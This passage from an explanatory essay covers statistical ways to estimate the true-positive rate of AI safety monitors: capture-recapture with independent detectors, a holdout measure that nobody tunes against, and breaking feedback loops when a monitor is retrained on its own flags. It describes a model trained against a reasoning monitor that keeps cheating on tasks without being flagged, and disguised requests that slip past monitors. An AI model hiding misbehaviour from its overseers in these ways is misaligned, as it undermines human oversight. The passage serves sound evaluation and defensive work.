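Economists often read too much into such null results. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 density tests with data from 36 published studies and found that over 44% of them could not rule out a 50% upward jump at the threshold. The test can also miss manipulation in both directions. In McCrary's example, teachers raise some pupils' marks above a pass mark and lower as many others below it, so the two groups cancel out and the density shows no jump.

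### Two independent detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. An operator can estimate the number of harmful cases in the same way, by comparing those found by two different methods. Suppose the monitor finds 80 harmful cases in a month, users report 20, and 16 are in both groups. The monitor found 16 of the 20 reported cases, so its TPR seems to be 80%, which implies about 100 harmful cases in all.

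The Chapman estimate adjusts this calculation to reduce its bias in small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each method and m is the overlap. Here it gives 81 × 21 / 17 − 1, or about 99. The two methods found 84 different cases, so about 15 escaped both. The standard error is about nine cases, which means that the monitor's TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 95%.

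The calculation requires reviewers to remove false positives from both lists and match the cases correctly. It also requires the methods to be independent, so that a case the monitor catches is no more likely than any other to attract a report. If they are not independent, the estimate is roughly

N × (p₁ × p₂) / p₁₂,

where N is now the true number of cases, p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each method finds, and p₁₂ is the share that both find.

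Suppose there are really 200 harmful cases. Half are conspicuous, and of those the monitor catches 80% and users independently report 20%. The other half are disguised, and neither method finds any of them. The counts are still 80, 20 and 16, because the disguised cases don't appear in them. The formula gives 200 × (0.4 × 0.1) / 0.08, or 100 cases, so the estimated TPR is 80% when the true TPR is 40%. Adaptation tends to cause this kind of error, since someone who disguises a request to fool a monitor may fool people too.

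The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor blocks harmful answers before users see them, users will mostly report the cases it missed, so the two methods overlap less. With an overlap of four instead of 16, the Chapman estimate is 339, even if there are only 100 cases. A third detector lets the operator estimate some of the dependence between methods, but cases that all three miss remain unobserved.

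OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it said that the monitor of its internal coding agents had flagged every case that staff had separately reported. With complete overlap, the Chapman estimate of the total number of cases equals the number the monitor found, which, taken literally, would mean the monitor missed none.

How much weight this deserves depends first on the number of reports. Even if staff reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, a monitor that caught all ten reported cases could still miss up to 26% of cases overall, at 95% confidence. If it caught all of 30 reported cases, the limit would be about 10%, and with 300 it would be 1%.

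Staff also tend to report conspicuous cases, which the monitor probably catches more easily too. Suppose 30% of an agent's misbehaviour is obvious enough for staff to notice, and the monitor catches 99% of that but only 30% of the rest. Its TPR would be about 51%, but an estimate based on staff reports would be about 99%. More reports would not correct this. OpenAI could learn more about the hidden cases by seeding its agents' records with misbehaviour that red-teamers had tried to conceal.

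### A measure that nobody tunes against

An operator can keep a second measure that isn't used to train the monitor, set its threshold or penalise anyone. People then have less reason to adapt to it, and developers can't fit their systems to it by accident.

The model in the earlier example cheated on 100 of 10,000 tasks. After training with a penalty for flags, it still cheated on 40, but the monitor of its reasoning flagged none. If the developer also had a separate program that inspected the finished work and caught half of all cheating, that program would have found 50 cases before the training and 20 afterwards. The developer could then conclude that cheating had fallen by 60%, rather than by the 100% suggested by the monitor's flags.

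This conclusion holds only if the second measure catches the same share of cheating before and after. That is plausible if hiding a plan in the reasoning doesn't affect the finished work. It would be much less plausible if the second measure were another AI judge reading the same reasoning.

If the developer now adds the second program's flags to the penalty, the model may learn to cheat in ways that neither check detects. Both counts could then fall to zero while the cheating continued, and the developer would need a third measure to detect it.

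Using reserved attacks to choose between versions of a monitor also makes them less reliable as a measure, though more slowly, because the winning version's score is partly luck, like the lowest flag count among ten versions of a model. The company can get an unbiased estimate for the winning version only from attacks that played no part in the choice. It should therefore divide its reserved attacks into batches and record which batches have already influenced a decision.

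Covert tests at airports come close to a reserved measure. Screeners in the EU must retrain if they score too low on projected images, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to those scores. If covert-test results had risen along with the scores on projected images, familiarity with the images would not have fully explained the rise. But with about 300 covert tests a year, chance could produce a difference of nearly seven percentage points between two years, so only a large improvement would have been clear. The covert tests also weren't completely separate, because auditors discussed the results with the screeners involved.

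### Retraining on the monitor's own flags

Many operators retrain a monitor on cases that reviewers have labelled. If reviewers read only flagged cases, the monitor influences its own training data, and its blind spots can last indefinitely.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this loop in software that decides where to send police (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017). In their simplest model, one officer patrols one of two neighbourhoods each day. The software chooses the neighbourhood by drawing a ball from an urn, where red balls stand for the first neighbourhood and black balls for the second, and then puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. A neighbourhood with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, which lead to more recorded crime.

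If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives settles at a random value rather than reliably at 50%. The distribution of that value depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including 90% to 10%.

If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose half the balls in the urn are red, for the first neighbourhood, and half are black, for the second. The odds that the next new ball is red are 10 to 11, so the red share tends to fall. For each later ball, the odds of red are 10/11 of the ratio of red to black balls in the urn at that point, so the red share keeps falling towards zero.

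That result describes the very long run. If the urn keeps every ball, going from an even split to ten to one would take roughly a 100-billion-fold increase in black balls. The process is much faster if the software discards old crime data, as real systems often do. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. The first district should have received 57% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged on assigning it all of them.

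Residents report crimes regardless of where police patrol, so including these reports in the data weakens the feedback loop. Suppose two neighbourhoods have crime rates of 10% and 20%, and the software gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes. The first neighbourhood should get a third of the patrols, but by the paper's formula it gets 27%. This is much better than no patrols, though the figure depends on residents of both neighbourhoods being equally likely to report crime.

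Ensign and colleagues remedy this by discarding a larger share of discovered crimes in places that the police visit more often. If the software sends police to one of two neighbourhoods 90% of the time, it discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The urn then converges to the true ratio of crime rates. When the researchers filtered the data this way in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct values. Weighting each discovered crime by one over the chance of a visit has the same effect without discarding data.

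A similar loop can occur in the running example. Suppose 500 of the month's 1,000 harmful exchanges use a familiar style and 500 use a new one, and the monitor catches 95% of the familiar cases but only 5% of the new ones. Reviewers who read every flag find 475 familiar cases and 25 new ones, so the new style seems to make up 5% of harmful exchanges when it actually makes up half.

Retraining can then make the problem worse. If the company treats unflagged exchanges as harmless, its training data contain 25 examples of the new style labeled "harmful" and 475 labeled "harmless". The retrained monitor may learn to ignore the new style altogether. Next month's flags would contain even fewer examples of it, and precision could look excellent.

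The company can break the loop by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If reviewers read one in 1,000, each harmful exchange they find in the sample counts as 1,000, while each flagged harmful exchange counts as one. The estimate for the new style then averages 25 + 0.475 × 1,000 = 500, the correct number. The company should also leave unreviewed exchanges out of the training data, or at least not treat them as certainly harmless.

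The 0.475 is the expected number of finds in about 10,000 reviews, so reviewers would find a missed example of the new style only about once every two months. A company that wants to retrain sooner can sample more heavily from exchanges with suspicious scores or topics. It can also add attacks from red-teamers and user reports to the training data, but should leave them out of the weighted estimate because it doesn't know their chance of selection.
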